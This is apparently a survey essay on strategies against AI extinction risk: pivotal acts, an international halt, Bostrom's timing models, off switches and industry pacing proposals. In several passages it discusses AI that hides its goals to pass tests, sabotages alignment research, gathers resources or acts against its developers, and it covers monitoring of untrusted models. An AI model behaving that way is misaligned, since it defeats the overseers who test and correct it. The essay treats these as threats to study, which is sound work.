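Critch agrees that if the first safe AGI leaves other projects running, one of them will probably cause human extinction. But Critch thinks the lab that built it does not have to stop them by itself, because it could show influential outsiders what its AI can do and help them regulate the other projects. Critch also wants people to develop ways of destroying hardware in an emergency, such as when an AGI has leaked onto the internet, as long as AGI labs are not the ones planning to build these tools.

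Critch's follow-up, *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes*, gives the example of an "AI immune system", in which devices around the world would use electromagnetic pulses to shut down computers running rogue AI. Several countries and companies would each build a part of it. Yudkowsky replied that this sounds less frightening only because it is vague. Someone would have to monitor every computer in the world and decide what to do about countries that refused. He said he had talked about burning GPUs "to be frank about these things being scary".

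Readers of Critch's first essay replied that supporters of pivotal acts had considered persuasion, but thought it even less likely to work than a pivotal act. Events since then partly support Critch. ChatGPT helped to change MIRI's strategy, and the Hugging Face attack led to a bill to ban superintelligence, though persuasion has not yet produced a halt.

### Power, legitimacy and danger

A pivotal act could also give a few people enormous power. Arbital's *Moral hazards in AGI development* warns that the people directing an AGI might declare themselves "God-Emperors", and that anyone overseeing them would face the same temptation. This risk is worse with a limited AI than with a friendly superintelligence, because a limited AI keeps taking orders and its users remain tempted to misuse it. MIRI's 2017 strategy was to give the AI as little power as possible and postpone decisions about the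 long-term future. But an AI that can stop every rival project gives its owners a monopoly, and the strategy relied on them to be trustworthy.

Dai objected that nobody had worked out a fair way to govern such a project, and that its need for speed and secrecy would rule out broad public consent. A lab would be enforcing its own judgement, unlike a state that attacked a data centre under the MIRI agreement, which would be enforcing rules that governments had accepted. Secrecy would also make mistakes harder to catch. Some published security proofs for widely used cryptographic systems turned out years later to rest on a wrong assumption, even though anyone could check them.

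Byrnes replied that the plan's supporters had always considered it very bad, but thought every other plan was worse. Dai therefore needs to compare it with an alternative, not just list its faults. Dai's alternative was to delay AI while people raised human intelligence. Byrnes doubts that this would work, but a delay would not require a small team to be right about its own AI on the first attempt.

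The strongest argument that a pivotal act is too dangerous comes from Yudkowsky himself. People could probably do whatever an AI too weak to be a threat could do, yet they have not managed to stop AI development. An AI able to stop it would therefore be strong enough to kill everyone if misaligned. Developers also could not train the AI by trial and error, because they could not make a thousand attempts at a task like destroying the world's chips.

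Critch agrees that no safe, weak AI could stop all other projects, and concludes that nobody should attempt to stop them alone. Yudkowsky concludes that developers have to align a dangerous AI. In 2022 he said he would accept an AGI that could carry out a pivotal task if it had less than a 50% chance of killing more than a billion people.

Other critics would have the first safe AGI do more alignment research before anyone tried anything drastic, or help people defend themselves, for example by developing vaccines. The reader who suggested the defensive approach later conceded that less careful projects might overtake a cautious one, which is the problem a pivotal act is meant to solve.

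### What counts as a pivotal act

In *“Pivotal Acts” means something specific*, Raemon (2022) complained that people were using the term for anything that delays AGI by a few years or decades. Rob Bensinger of MIRI replied that a delay can count if someone has a plan to use the extra time to achieve lasting safety.

The researcher Jan Kulveit would rather drop the term because it encourages people to look for heroic actions. Firefighters might save a nuclear power plant, but most of its safety comes from many layers of protection. Bensinger answered that AGI destroys the world by default, and that the present won't lead smoothly to a good future without major deliberate actions. Kulveit's approach works well if one layer can stop failures that another misses. Pessimists doubt that any combination of layers would hold against a superintelligence.

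In December 2025, Dai described MIRI's old plan as building a friendly AI "to take over the world". Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, objected that none of Arbital's examples of a "pivotal act" amounts to taking over the world. Habryka uses the term for any sufficiently decisive step, including the international ban that MIRI now wants. Jessica Taylor, a former MIRI researcher, replied that MIRI had then believed a pivotal act required AGI. Taylor had once suggested using AI to make billions of dollars, and was told that the act had to be much bigger. MIRI also expected the limited AI to be far ahead of its competitors, which would concentrate power in the hands of its owners. Taylor did not claim that MIRI definitely meant to carry out the act itself. After the exchange, Dai changed the description to "world-altering".

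Habryka is right about the definition of a pivotal act, though Taylor correctly describes what MIRI had in mind. Arbital defines a pivotal act by its effect, so a treaty could qualify. But Arbital classifies even a world government that closely monitors dangerous technologies as a borderline case. By Bensinger's reasoning, a temporary halt would be pivotal only if people used it to achieve something lasting, such as solving alignment.

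### Who still defends using an AI

Those who still defend the AI-enabled version mostly treat it as a last resort. If a race forced a leading lab to pursue AGI, Habryka would want it to try something on Arbital's list, although he calls this "terribly reckless". A MIRI employee similarly advised the leading labs to choose whichever act would be easiest to align. One reader objected that people who keep making AI more capable have shown too little judgement to be trusted with it.

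*If we solve alignment, do we die anyway?* suggests that if only a few groups had AGI and they had similar values, they could act together to stop it from spreading further, perhaps by having their AIs monitor the whole world. Without such cooperation, each group might fear that another would strike first, and the danger would grow as more groups obtained AGI. The essay compares this plan to nuclear non-proliferation agreements and notes that only nine countries have nuclear weapons so far.

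A coalition of governments would have more legitimacy than a single lab, and its members would have less reason to race one another. But this version requires both aligned AGI and cooperation between rivals. If rivals can cooperate that closely, most pessimists would prefer that they cooperate before anyone builds AGI.

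## Costs and dangers of going without general AI

If rival governments agreed to stop AGI, the largest possible loss would be years of life, because a safe superintelligence might cure most diseases and even ageing.

### Lives lost during a delay

Roughly 60 million people die each year, or about 0.7% of a world population that Our World in Data (2023) now puts at 8.2 billion. Suppose a safe superintelligence would end all deaths the moment it arrived. If it were built a year later, about 0.7% of people would die in the meantime. Extinction would kill everyone, so the delay would save as many lives on average as it lost if it lowered the risk of extinction by about 0.7 percentage points.

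This assumes that superintelligence would certainly have saved the people who die during that year. If it had a 50% chance of killing them instead, waiting costs them only half as much. The break-even point also falls if superintelligence would do less for people:

| Assumption about superintelligence | Cut in risk that justifies a year's delay |
|---|---|
| Almost certainly safe, and ends all deaths | 0.7 points |
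| 50% risk of extinction, otherwise ends all deaths | 0.35 points |
| 90% risk of extinction, otherwise ends all deaths | 0.07 points |
| Almost certainly safe, but adds only 20 years to each life | 0.23 points |

In the last row, someone who dies during the delay misses 20 extra years of life. Extinction would take 60 years from the average person, which is the 40 or so they already have left plus the 20 extra.

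The length of the halt matters a lot. At the present rate, about 1.8 billion people would die during a thirty-year halt, equal to 22% of everyone now alive. Someone who thinks superintelligence would have a 90% chance of killing everyone if companies built it today could accept that loss if the halt lowered the risk to 87%, but someone who puts the risk at 10% could not accept it even if the halt removed the risk entirely. This calculation leaves out the years people live during the halt and everyone not yet born.

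### Bostrom's models

*Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) develops this kind of calculation much further. It considers only people alive today, and compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal disease.

His first model compares building superintelligence now with never building it. The average person has about 40 years left. If superintelligence gave everyone the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old, life expectancy would rise to about 1,400 years. Building it would therefore raise life expectancy as long as (1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40, where *x* is the risk of extinction. This holds for any risk below 97%. If superintelligence added only 20 years, the limit would be 33%.

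The second model lets people wait while safety research lowers the risk. Before launch, people die at a constant rate *m*₀ of 2.5% a year (one in 40), and after a successful launch at a rate *m*₁ of 0.07%. The risk falls at a continuous rate *r*. Life expectancy is then highest if people launch when the risk has fallen to

*P* = (*m*₀ − *m*₁)/(*m*₀ + *r*).

If research cuts the risk by 10% a year, *r* is about 0.105 and *P* is about 19%. Getting there takes 9.4 years from a starting risk of 50%, and 15.9 years from 99%. Bostrom's results for other cases include:

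| Yearly cut in risk | Starting risk 20% | Starting risk 50% | Starting risk 80% | Starting risk 99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now | Never launch |
| 1% | Launch now | Launch now | 14.3 years | 35.5 years |
| 10% | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years | 15.9 years |
| 50% | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years | 4.9 years |

The waits are longest when the risk is extreme and research is slow but still useful. Even then they are much shorter than a permanent ban.

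The model probably overstates the harm of waiting. A constant death rate of 2.5% a year gives the right average lifespan, but most people are young, so the current rate is only 0.7%. Using 0.7% in the formula lowers the acceptable risk from 19% to about 6% and lengthens the wait from a 50% starting risk from nine years to about 21. People now alive will die at a higher rate as they age, so the best wait in this model is somewhere between those two.

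The results also depend on how much people value the distant future. With a discount rate of 3% a year, the highest acceptable risk of extinction in the now-or-never choice falls from 97% to 44%, so a person who accepts a 97% risk must care almost as much about the year 3000 as about next year. The same discount rate raises the best delay from 14 years to 76 if the starting risk is 80% and research cuts it by 1% a year. That delay shrinks to 27 years if life after superintelligence would be twice as good.

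Bostrom also expects safety research to speed up once people have an AGI to study. In one version of the model, research cuts the risk at a rate of 70% a year for the first few months, 25% a year for the next year, and more slowly after that. If the risk is 50% when AGI arrives, people should wait another 1.3 years before deploying it. If AGI is five years away, it would even be worth hurrying to build it so that this faster research can start sooner.

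Pessimists would reject the advice because it assumes that people can safely study an AGI before deploying it. An AI that hid its goals could pass the tests. The leading developer would also need a long enough lead to pause, or rivals willing to pause too. Bostrom says that the models do not by themselves support any particular policy.

### Future people and consent

The mathematician Olle Haggstrom, in *Full speed ahead!*, objects that Bostrom leaves out future generations, who were central to his earlier work. Most people care about what happens after they die, and Haggstrom doubts that the average person would accept even a 1% chance of dying in an AI catastrophe in 2030 in exchange for a chance to live to 1,000. He wants at least a solid majority of the world's population to consent before anyone builds superintelligence.

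*The go/no-go model*, an online reply to Bostrom, illustrates the point about future people by comparing two deals. In the first, launching superintelligence has an *R*% chance of killing everyone. In the second, it certainly kills *R*% of people and gives the rest very long lives. Bostrom's models treat the deals as equal, but anyone who cares about future generations should prefer the second, because the survivors can have descendants. At the 19% risk that is acceptable under Bostrom's formula, the second deal would kill about 1.6 billion people. Few governments would agree to that, even though the second deal is better than the first.

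These objections are reasons not to base policy on the models, but the deaths during a halt still matter. A halt would most harm the old and the sick, who cannot wait for a safer design. Bostrom argues that giving priority to the worst off is therefore a reason to build superintelligence sooner.

Medical progress made without general AI would make delaying it less harmful. In one of Bostrom's examples, people become confident that deaths from ageing will fall by 90% within five years. A 50-year delay would then harm them less than a ten-year delay would now. So supporters of a halt have a strong reason to fund medical research, including narrow AI for medicine.

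### Money and growth

Scher and colleagues admit that their agreement would impose costs on industry and financial markets and give up America's lead in AI. The immediate cost could be large. In August, Fortune (2025) reported an estimate that AI data centre spending was nearing 2% of US GDP and a McKinsey projection that companies worldwide would need to invest $6.7 trillion in new data centres between 2025 and 2030. In December, Fortune (2025) reported that Deutsche Bank's analysts thought the US would have been close to recession that year without technology spending. Edwards (2026), in *Without AI spending, U.S. corporate investment in equipment would be negative*, reports a similar warning from the research firm Pantheon.

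The stock market adds to this dependence, because people spend more when their shares rise. The Economic Policy Institute's *How AI spending is impacting the U.S. economy* estimates that this extra spending and AI investment together add more than a percentage point to US growth. In an economy of about $30 trillion, that is at least $300 billion a year.

A halt would not remove all of this, since people could keep using existing models and would still need chips to run them. The institute also thinks AI shares are in a bubble, so investors may lose much of the money anyway. Shareholders, lenders who financed data centres, construction workers, and Taiwan's chip industry would suffer first from a halt. Bostrom warns that a recession could make people see the world as a fight over limited resources, which would strain the agreement further.

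The long-run loss is much harder to estimate. Goldman Sachs forecast in 2023 that generative AI could raise world output by 7% over ten years, while the economist Daron Acemoglu estimated in 2024 that AI would raise US productivity by less than 0.7% over a similar period. Both forecasts mostly cover the spread of AI that a halt would still allow. AGI might raise output far more. If it raised yearly growth from 3% to 10%, the world after a ten-year delay would be about half as rich as it could have been.

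Whether that wealth is worth a risk of extinction depends on how much people benefit from extra consumption. The economist Charles Jones finds that if each doubling of consumption adds the same amount to well-being, the gains from AI could justify a one-in-three chance of extinction. If the benefit of extra consumption shrinks faster than that, even unlimited wealth can improve life only by a limited amount. If that limit were 10%, for example, people should accept at most a 9% risk (1 − 1/1.1). Longer lives raise the acceptable risk again, so the economic case for a large gamble depends mainly on medical advances.

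### Hardware overhang

A halt could also make AI more dangerous once development resumes. While developers cannot do large training runs, computing power may accumulate and researchers may collect ideas they have not tried at scale. This hardware overhang and the unused ideas could then let developers jump ahead in months, leaving alignment researchers little time to study each new level of capability.

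The size of the jump depends on what the halt restricts. Suppose it lasts five years, and the world's AI computing power would otherwise double every year. Algorithms normally become three times as efficient each year, but restrictions on research slow the gain to 10%:

| What governments restrict | Growth in computing power | Gain from algorithms | Combined jump |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large training runs only | 32 times | 243 times | About 7,800 times |
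| Training runs and research | 32 times | 1.6 times | About 52 times |
| Training runs, research and chip production | None | 1.6 times | 1.6 times |

In the last row, factories make only enough chips to replace old ones. The MIRI agreement allows its Council to cap production this way, so supporters of a halt have a good answer to the problem, although the cap would leave fewer chips for harmless uses. Without a halt, developers would also get the full 7,800-fold gain, but over five years, and they could notice some failures along the way.

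There is little historical evidence of such jumps. AI Impacts' *Are There Examples of Overhang for Other Technologies?* examined several hundred graphs of technological progress for cases where an outside interruption was followed by rapid catch-up. The closest case was the land speed record. The Second World War stopped progress in 1939, while engineers developed jet engines for aircraft. Significant progress resumed only in 1963, when a jet-powered car broke the record. Speeds then rose very quickly for two years but did not quite return to the old trend.

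AI Impacts suggests several reasons why jumps are rare. Governments seldom lift a ban completely, investors and skilled workers leave the field, and suppliers improve their products more slowly after losing a major customer. These reasons apply at least partly to AI, since AI companies buy a large share of advanced chips.

However, a reader of AI Impacts pointed out that technological progress usually depends on research into the technology itself, whereas AI progress may depend mainly on computing power, which would keep getting cheaper during a pause. Companies would also keep buying chips to run existing models. The historical record is therefore a reason not to assume a jump, but it doesn't rule one out.

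Governments could avoid a sudden release by raising the limits gradually, as AI Impacts' *Cruxes for overhang* suggests. If they doubled the training limit every six months, developers would take almost three years to use up the 52-fold gain in the table. This works only if governments choose when to end the halt. If a court struck down the restrictions, or a government abandoned them after discovering a rival's secret project, developers could use the whole gain at once. A production cap would protect against that too, if governments had imposed it early.

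### Surveillance and concentrated power

Officials who watched chips and researchers to enforce a halt could turn the same powers against journalists or political opponents. Bostrom warns that a strong system of control might push the world toward totalitarianism. If a national ban exempted the military, AI work would move into secret programmes with less democratic oversight, and someone might use the results in a coup.

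The MIRI agreement has no military exemption, but it would give the US and Chinese governments unusual power over everyone else. Each could veto changes to the agreement, and a researcher in Brazil would need approval from the coalition those two governments lead to do a medium-sized training run. Governments could also keep using existing AI to monitor their own citizens.

Scher and colleagues at MIRI answer that the present course would concentrate power even more. A private company, possibly working with a government, would build superintelligence with little public oversight. They think one to ten people might control it, and if it was aligned with those people, they could gain unrivalled economic and military power. The researchers add that the US already conducts extensive surveillance, inspects nuclear facilities and restricts nuclear research. They would limit new powers through narrow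 laws, transparency and control by several countries.

This answer is strongest for people who don't share MIRI's pessimism, because only an obedient superintelligence could give its owners lasting power. Suppose an aligned superintelligence has a 50% chance of leading to a dictatorship. Someone who gives alignment a 95% chance of success would put the risk of dictatorship at about 48%, while a pessimist who gives it a 20% chance would put the risk at 10%. If a halt had a 0.3% chance each year of producing a dictatorship, the cumulative risk would reach the same 10% after 35 years. The pessimist would still prefer the halt, but mainly to avoid the 80% chance that alignment fails and nobody controls the superintelligence.

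A long halt therefore needs protections that last as long as it does. Courts could require warrants for monitoring researchers, and outside auditors could check how officials use the data, but such protections are weakest in the countries where citizens most need them.

### War over a violation

The MIRI agreement would let members bomb a data centre as a last resort, even though the country hosting it might have nuclear weapons. Members promise not to retaliate, which offers some protection between those that trust the evidence of a violation. But a member that believed itself innocent might break that promise, and a country outside the agreement would not have made it.

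Past attacks on weapons programmes have had mixed results. Israel bombed Iraq's Osirak reactor in 1981 without starting a wider war, but Iraq then expanded its secret nuclear programme. In 2003 the United States and its allies invaded Iraq over weapons that turned out not to exist. An attack on a suspected AI project could likewise lead to a larger secret effort or target a project that does not exist, especially since inspectors would find it hard to tell a forbidden cluster from an ordinary one.

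The danger also grows with each attack. If every strike on a nuclear-armed country had a 5% chance of leading to nuclear war, three strikes during a halt would bring the chance to 14%. Most pessimists would prefer that to likely extinction from AI, since some people would probably survive a nuclear war, but someone who put the risk from AI at 5% would not.

A race could also cause a war. Scher and colleagues warn that advanced AI may undermine nuclear deterrence and give countries a reason to strike first. A government that expected its rival's superintelligence to leave it defenceless might attack before the rival finished building it. The halt would replace that danger with disputes about compliance, which leave more room for negotiation if both sides are willing to let inspectors in.

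### Other catastrophes

Superintelligence might protect people from engineered pandemics, nuclear war and dangerous technologies not yet invented. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (McAleese, 2022) argues that delaying superintelligence lowers the total risk if the danger from AI is high compared with these other dangers, and tends to raise it if the danger from AI is low.

Suppose a halt lasts thirty years, and other dangers have a 0.1% chance of ending humanity each year until a safe superintelligence removes them. If the halt lowers the risk from AI from 50% to 20%, the chance of survival rises from 50% to about 78%. If it lowers that risk only from 5% to 3%, the chance of survival falls from 95% to about 94%. The other dangers would have to be far greater than this to outweigh the benefit that pessimists expect from a halt.

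A halt would also prevent some other dangers. More capable AI could quickly put many people out of work, make larger cyberattacks possible, or help terrorists design biological weapons. Scher and colleagues doubt that defences would always keep up, because some attacks may be much cheaper than protecting against them. Even where defenders eventually win, attackers may have the advantage for several years.

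Stopping now would still leave people with the dangers of existing models, including those that anyone can download. Bostrom points out that more advanced AI could have helped defend against these dangers. Without it, governments would have to rely on vaccines, better ventilation and more secure software, all of which people can improve with existing or narrow AI.

### Whether a halt favours careless developers

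A halt stops only the developers who obey it, so if one country paused alone, its most careful companies would lose their lead to whoever kept going. Bostrom fears that an international ban that not everyone followed would leave AI development to the least cooperative states and to secret programmes. He prefers that the leading developer slow down voluntarily while it is ahead, because the pause then ends when a competitor catches up. However, such a pause may last only a few months.

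A global halt can lower the risk even if only careless developers break it, because they would have fewer chips and would have to work in secret. Suppose a careful developer's superintelligence has a 20% chance of killing everyone and a careless one's has an 80% chance. If the careful developer would otherwise finish first, the halt lowers the risk as long as the careless developer has less than a 25% chance of secretly building superintelligence, but with poor enforcement the chance could easily be higher.

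Pessimists worry less that a halt by careful developers would let a careless one build superintelligence first, because they think care makes little difference when nobody knows how to align it. Suppose the risk of catastrophe is 90% if a careful developer builds it and 95% if a careless one does. Halting then lowers the overall risk unless the careless developer is more than about 95% likely to succeed in building it.

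## What pessimists propose if no halt can be secured

Governments may never agree to a halt, or may agree only after a disaster, so pessimists have proposed fallbacks. Some still need rival governments to cooperate, others need only one government or company to act, and a few need no one else's help.

### An off switch for later

If there isn't the political will to impose a moratorium, MIRI's second choice is an "off switch", meaning the legal and technical capacity to shut down dangerous AI projects around the world if leaders later decide to. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025) says governments would need to work out in advance where the large data centres are, who may order a shutdown, and how to cut off a data centre if the first method fails. The switch could have several levels, so that officials could briefly stop one kind of AI work without starting a moratorium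 that lasts decades.

Governments have built very little of this, although the White House took steps in September 2026 to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents.

Building an off switch in advance would let a halt begin sooner, though it would give no extra time until somebody used it. Barnett and Scher expect building one to take months or more. If leaders started only after a disaster and needed six months, the tasks that AI can complete would become about three times as long in that period, at the rate METR reported in November 2026. People who aren't pessimistic about alignment can also support an off switch, because the same powers would help against terrorists who misuse AI.

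The hard part of having a switch to shut down a country's AI industry is knowing when to use it. Suppose a real emergency has a 2% chance of happening in any year, and a warning system catches 90% of emergencies but raises a false alarm in 10% of years without one. Only about one alarm in six would then be real, and a government that had stopped its AI industry several times over false alarms might ignore the next one. The switch would also fail if dangerous models had already spread to too many computers, or if someone seized control of the switch to shut down rivals.

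Leaders may need a disaster to change their minds, so MIRI wants laws and plans ready in case a serious one happens that people can still respond to. Barnett and Scher give examples of such warning events, including an AI that slowly gathers resources and one that tries and fails to act against its developers. They caution that people interpret the same evidence differently, and that governments may fix only the fault that caused the disaster.

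The Hugging Face attack was a partial test of whether a serious incident would lead to a halt. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, called it the first security breach he had felt "viscerally" and said it forced the company to pause its own model training. But no government imposed a halt. A worse incident might persuade more people to support one, but pessimists fear that the first truly dangerous AI would give no warning.

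### The employees' letter

A week after OpenAI disclosed the attack, AI company employees asked the US government, in an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier", for an international effort to develop the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". They did not ask anyone to slow down yet. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, reported that senior executives were among the signatories.

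The lab employees who signed the open letter wanted the government's help because a company that slows down alone loses ground to the others. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* that OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the letter. By the first evening, nearly 10% of Anthropic's staff had signed, as had about 3% of OpenAI's and 2% of Google DeepMind's.

Soares called the letter "progress" but thought it badly understated the danger. He said experts disagree about whether the chance of AI destroying civilisation is 2–20% or above 90%, and that officials would immediately close a bridge if engineers disagreed about it in that way. The signatories wanted time to "develop security measures" and "strengthen oversight". Soares doubted that either would do much against an AI that was rapidly improving itself, and would have asked for the option to stop.

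Mowshowitz agreed with much of this, but thought the letter would have lost many signatures if it had used the word "stop". The signatories disagreed about stopping. Micah Carroll of OpenAI wrote that people might urgently need a coordinated slowdown or an indefinite ban, while a colleague who also signed was against stopping at all. Because the letter's wording was vague, both could support the same preparations. One reader of Mowshowitz's post expected the letter to have little effect, because the US government does not want to give international bodies control over important technology. Another, who sometimes speaks to policymakers, said that such letters make it easier for policymakers to justify acting.

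### Amodei's speed limit

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026) for companies to improve their models more slowly so that safety work could keep up. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026) outlined a law to bring this about. Companies would have to assess the risks of their models, submit to outside testing and audits, and let independent evaluators work inside their offices. The government could block risky training runs. The law would also limit the speed of recursive self-improvement by making a company wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one.

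Anthropic has begun with a voluntary 14-day wait. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, reports that it also delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks. Amodei said the wait could grow over time, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026).

Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, finds Anthropic's offer to slow down hopelessly inadequate. He compares AI development to driving at 90 km/h through thick fog near the Grand Canyon, and the offer to slowing down to 85. He optimistically assumes that six more generations of models would come between the start of rapid self-improvement and the most dangerous systems. Waiting 14 days for each generation would total 12 weeks, while waiting 60 to 90 days would total 12 to 18 months.

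The real delay would be shorter, because researchers could keep working with older models during each wait. A company could also reduce the number of waits by making each new model a bigger improvement on the last, but that would make the new model's mistakes harder to catch.

Amodei calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable". He does not want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first, expects great benefits from the technology, and believes people can build it safely. If he is right about safety, a few months of testing may be enough to find the mistakes in each model. A pessimist expects the tests to miss the most dangerous mistakes, so a longer wait helps only if researchers use it to develop better tests.

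*On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) supports Amodei's view that federal law should set a minimum standard and leave companies liable for harm, but calls even Anthropic's safety practices "woefully inadequate" for superintelligence. For pessimists, the most useful part of the plan is probably the government's power to block training, because a government could keep using it for as long as the danger lasted. The evaluators would also give officials some of the information that an off switch requires.

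### OpenAI's limits on superintelligence

On the day Amodei's plan appeared, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed a different approach in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. AI companies would agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, and would have to show that their safeguards were sufficient before passing each one. Faisal (2026) reports in *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control* that the limits could rise as safety techniques improved and people became more capable.

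Altman and Brockman wrote that they "would rather never build superintelligence" than give up human control. They also accept that people might be unable to control even a perfectly aligned AI if it were far beyond their understanding, which is close to Aguirre's argument in *Control Inversion*. This is a large concession from a company trying to build superintelligence. But the proposal sets no level that AI may never pass, and the education writer Stephen Downes (2026), in *People must remain in control of the future*, reads it as a fancy way of saying "there are no limits".

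The proposed measure is perplexity, which Kaplan criticised as incomplete and easy to game. It is also a poor guide to how far AI exceeds people. Researchers at the nonprofit Redwood Research found in 2022 that even fairly small language models predicted the next piece of text better than people did, although the models were far less capable than people at most other things. Companies would therefore need separate tests to determine what a given perplexity meant for human control.

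These limits could in principle hold AI back for decades if companies had to prove that they could control the next level of capability and were unable to. They could also cause no delay if companies judged their own safeguards, so a pessimist would want someone outside the companies to judge them.

Slowing AI development might still matter a great deal if alignment research is only slightly behind. One person Mowshowitz quotes used to think slowing down was pointless, but changed his mind after seeing how much AI agents sped up the best alignment researchers. He wrote that six extra months "might decide how this goes". Scher and colleagues think the research may take decades, in which case six months would help much less.

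### Deterrence by sabotage

If governments will not cooperate, fear of one another might still hold them back. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and the technology entrepreneur Alexandr Wang argue that no great power would let a rival build a superintelligence undisturbed. The rival could use it to dominate everyone else, or could lose control of it, which would endanger everyone. Other states would therefore try to wreck the project. They might start by spying on it and secretly corrupting its training runs, then attack its power supply, and finally bomb it. A government that expected this would have little reason to start such a project. Hendrycks and colleagues call this arrangement mutual assured AI malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction.

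Threats by states to attack AI projects could slow AI for as long as governments believed them, and they require no treaty. But a state has to discover a project, decide what to do and carry out the attack before the project succeeds. If that takes six months, a project that needs only four would succeed first. AI that automates research would make such fast projects more likely.

Barnett and Scher point out that the strategy also requires AI companies to keep terrorists from stealing their models while leaving their projects open enough for foreign governments to monitor and sabotage. Training currently takes thousands of chips, which makes projects easier to find and attack, but that may change.

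The other main objection is that sabotage could start a war. Under the MIRI agreement, countries would have accepted common limits before anyone attacked. Without such limits, the victim might not know why it had been attacked, or might think the attacker was trying to overtake it. Supporters can point to Stuxnet, a computer worm that destroyed around a thousand Iranian uranium centrifuges in about 2010 without starting a war. However, Iran replaced the centrifuges and went on enriching uranium. More destructive attacks would delay an AI project for longer but would also be more likely to provoke retaliation.

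Barnett and Scher rate the risk of war as high and the risk of losing control of AI as medium. They think making the threats reliable might take so much coordination that the result would resemble an international off switch. Rivals would then need much of the cooperation this strategy was meant to make unnecessary.

### One country stops alone

A country can also halt its own AI development without waiting for others. If the United States did this, Scher and colleagues estimate that a Chinese company would catch up in about six months. Barnett and Scher think a domestic halt is unlikely to last long, but that the US could use its lead to negotiate an international one. Stopping first would be a sacrifice, so it would show other governments that the US took the danger seriously.

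Nuclear testing provides precedents for both success and failure. In June 1963, President Kennedy announced that the US would not test nuclear weapons in the atmosphere as long as other states did not. The US, Britain and the Soviet Union signed a treaty banning such tests less than two months later, although they had been negotiating since 1958. In August 1985, Mikhail Gorbachev stopped all Soviet nuclear tests and invited the US to do the same. The US kept testing, and the Soviet Union resumed in February 1987.

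Six months would probably be enough to finish a nearly complete agreement, but not to negotiate one from scratch. A domestic halt would therefore work best after the US and China had planned inspections. Tighter controls on chip exports might lengthen the American lead, while the theft of a leading model could end it immediately. If the talks failed, the US would have to resume development with a smaller lead or let China go first. Barnett and Scher conclude that if the lead is small, the two countries probably have to stop together.

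### Having AI do the alignment research

If development continues, safety researchers can try to use AI to solve alignment before AI becomes too dangerous. Carlsmith calls automated alignment researchers one possible "waystation" on the path to safe superintelligence. A company would build AI that was good at research but that it could still handle safely, and run many copies. Their discoveries would let the company safely handle a better AI researcher, so it could build one and repeat the process.

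Carlsmith suggests that AI could also help develop whole brain emulation, or help governments negotiate and monitor a pause. He adds that AI may not help much with a pause if the main obstacle is political will.

Automated research could get more safety work done before dangerous AI arrives, though it does not delay that arrival. If AI makes labour twelve times as productive, as Anthropic's staff informally estimate, Cotra's model implies that research would go about 3.5 times as fast (√12) without more computing power. Six months of research would then produce about 21 months of progress. Theoretical work on alignment needs less computing power, so it might speed up more, but even a twelvefold speed-up would produce only six years of progress in those six months.

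One of pessimists' two main objections to using AI to solve alignment is that any AI able to do so would already be dangerous. Yudkowsky thinks the problem is so hard that an AI would have to understand minds, plans and deception very well to solve it, and that this understanding would let it defeat its developers. Supporters reply that the first AIs to do this research need not solve the whole problem. Thousands of copies with roughly human ability could improve the tools for inspecting the next model, much as human researchers would, without being able to take over. This reply is reasonable if alignment can be solved in small steps, but it fails if some essential step requires more insight than any safe AI has.

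The other objection is that people could not tell whether the answers were right. A misaligned AI might sabotage its research, and even an honest one might produce convincing mistakes. Supporters reply that checking research is often easier than doing it. For example, researchers can secretly train a model to have a harmful goal and see whether an AI's proposed method finds it. That tests the method against flaws people know how to create, but a superintelligence might have flaws nobody has thought of.

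Developers can reduce the danger by restricting what untrusted models can do and monitoring them closely while they work.

### Greenblatt's plans

How much of this research gets done depends on how much companies and governments are willing to give up for it. Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at Redwood Research, sorted strategies by the political will available in *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk* (2025):

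| Plan | Who takes the risk seriously | Time available for safety |
|---|---|---|
| A | Governments, which reach a strong international agreement | Around ten years |
| B | The US government, which makes a longer American lead a top priority | One to three years |
| C | The leading company, which is willing to spend its lead on safety | Two to nine months |
| D | Ten to thirty employees at a company that is mostly unconcerned | Almost no extra time |

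If research ran 3.5 times as fast, Plan C would provide the equivalent of about 7 to 31 months of safety work, and Plan A about 35 years. Pessimists who think alignment needs decades would therefore still want an agreement, even if they expected AI to be very good at the research.

Each plan involves different work. Under Plan A, researchers could take the time to look for a new and safer way of building AI. Under Plan D, a small team would have to choose easy measures that the company would tolerate, such as better monitoring, and collect evidence that might persuade its managers to slow down. Greenblatt's scheme is useful to a pessimist because it identifies work that people can do at every level of political will, though a plan that suits the available will can still be far too weak for the problem.

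The levels can also change. After the employees' letter, the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo became substantially more optimistic about which plan the world would follow, although he stressed that his probabilities were guesses. Mowshowitz notes that the difference between Plans C and D depends on how much of its lead a company must give up to count as taking the risk seriously. He does not expect that companies will often be willing to give up all of it.

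Plan B may be the most uncomfortable for pessimists, because a government that wants a longer lead may use that lead to race. Barnett and Scher call a US national project to build superintelligence first "reckless and dangerous". They still study how to make such a project safer, including how it could recognise that its strategy was too dangerous. A project that recognised this might then use its lead to bring about a global halt.

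### Hardening society

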